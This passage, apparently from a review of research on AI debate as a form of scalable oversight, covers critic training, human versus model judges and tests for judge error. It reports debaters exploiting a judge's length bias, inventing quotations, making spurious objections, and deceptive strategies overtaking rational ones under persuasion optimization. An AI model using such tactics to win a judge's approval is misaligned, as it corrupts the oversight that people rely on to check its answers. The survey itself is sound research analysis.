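Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The impersonation didn't develop. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak instead of falling. Training with a reward based on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability may be more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

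But the critic searched for weaknesses in the judge too. In early versions with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting it to 150 words solved this problem but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic still learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

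Rebuttal helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttal may therefore be most useful when the judge can't check a false accusation for itself. The verdicts improved even though the solver replied with capital letters and accusations of its own.

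Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used search instead of training. The proposer and the critic each searched for their best move against the other. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic search harder brought little further improvement.

### Where winning and accuracy part

Reading comprehension is a favourable test for debate, because the debaters can supply the sentences the judge is missing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and broader study, compared methods on nine tasks, including maths, logic, science questions and questions about images, with language models as the judges. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every task, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters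 had an article that the judge couldn't read. On the other tasks, its benefit over the judge alone was small or absent.

In the 2024 study, more persuasive debaters still tended to produce more accurate verdicts, but the relationship was weaker than Khan and colleagues had found. Best-of-n search had little effect. Arnesen and colleagues interpreted the results less favourably, as a failure to replicate the earlier findings outside reading comprehension.

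When a lone consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. A developer who rewarded the consultant for persuading the judge would therefore reinforce its mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge did slightly worse if the first speaker was right, but much better if the first speaker was wrong.

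Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, searched for debating strategies instead of individual arguments. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. They tested the instructions against each other in debates about stories, and in each of 20 generations a language model wrote new versions of the winners. In one run, the strategies' ratings for winning correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. In most comparisons, strategies selected for winning generalized better to new questions than strategies selected for helping the judge find the truth.

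The correlation offers limited reassurance because it came from the smallest model and only 10 questions, and it included a family of deliberately inept strategies that Reedi and colleagues kept bad as a control. Strategies that both lose debates and confuse the judge would produce a strong correlation even if the good strategies showed none. In another run, rational strategies led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The original deceptive instructions told the debater to lie or invent data. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimize for persuasion alone.

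### Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Most of these experiments used models instead of people as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study, tested whether human and model judges respond to debate in the same way. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study recruited 507 people across several setups and balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Every judge chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. The models in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

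| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who heard from a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so only debate seemed to help. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates and 80 judged a consultant. With groups that small, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between 57.6% and the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group's improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is more reliable because it compares the same people before and after.

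The title also overgeneralizes about models, since GPT-5.2 improved. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had much less to learn than the people did. To make the comparison fairer, the study instructed some models to hold a false belief. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as a judge from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The study acknowledges that a model may keep the false belief because it is following the instruction, which isn't true of a person with a sincere false belief.

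Even with these reservations, a developer can't assume that an argument that improves a model's verdicts will also improve a person's. The size of an effect may differ too. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy by 22 points with a model judge but by 10 with people. Someone who had tested only the model would have greatly overestimated how much people need an opponent against a persuasive consultant.

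When the judge is human, this mismatch lowers $\rho$, the accuracy of the debater's judge model. The debater may also prepare for the wrong rebuttals if it plans for the ones that convince a model. When the judge is itself a model, as in much of AI training, the mismatch disappears and the results with model judges apply more directly.

### Questions without an answer key

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, and much of it from questions that a debater can settle by quoting a text. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge became less accurate when it saw only the arguments, because lying for the wrong answer was easier without quotations, and more accurate when it saw only the quotations. The opponent's ability to produce checkable evidence may therefore matter more than its skill in arguing.

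Questions of value often have no such evidence. Suppose both debaters agree that the footbridge has cracks and that closing it would add an hour to some children's walk to school, but disagree about whether the town should close it. An opponent can correct a false claim about the cracks, but can't quote a sentence proving that the judge has given too much weight to the children's inconvenience. If a search finds a description of the tired children that strongly moves the judge, the opponent can only reply with another moving description. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive or flattering arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones in subjective areas than in maths. Arcadia Alignment worries more generally that, on questions whose answers are hard to verify, models will become convincing faster than they become accurate.

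Recent studies of contested claims only partly fill the gap. The October 2026 study compares its results with those of Rahman and colleagues, who studied debates on controversial claims in 2025 and found smaller gains for human judges. But Rahman and colleagues also sorted judges by whether they held a mainstream or a sceptical view, and counted the mainstream view as correct, so these claims still had an answer key.

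Competitive policy debate comes closer to a real dispute about values. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches more than three million pieces of evidence from school and college tournaments and uses agents to draft, criticise and revise arguments. It won 17 of 20 simulated debates against cases written by people, judged by another language model. Five experienced coaches also rated a small sample of its arguments above human ones. These results show that search can help a system win arguments about policy, but nobody can say whether the judge chose the right side.

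Researchers can still detect some judge errors without an answer key by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the speaking order. In the October 2026 study, debaters spoke simultaneously because earlier work on subjective questions suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Suppose a judge hears every debate once in each speaking order and reverses its verdict in 20% of the debates. Whichever answer is better, one of the two verdicts in each of those debates must be wrong, so at least 10% of all the verdicts are wrong.

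The same test works for length, formatting or confident language. It can't reveal a judge who always gives too much weight to the same emotional appeal, because the verdicts would be consistent. If the opponent has no equally strong appeal to make, a debater could exploit that quirk repeatedly.
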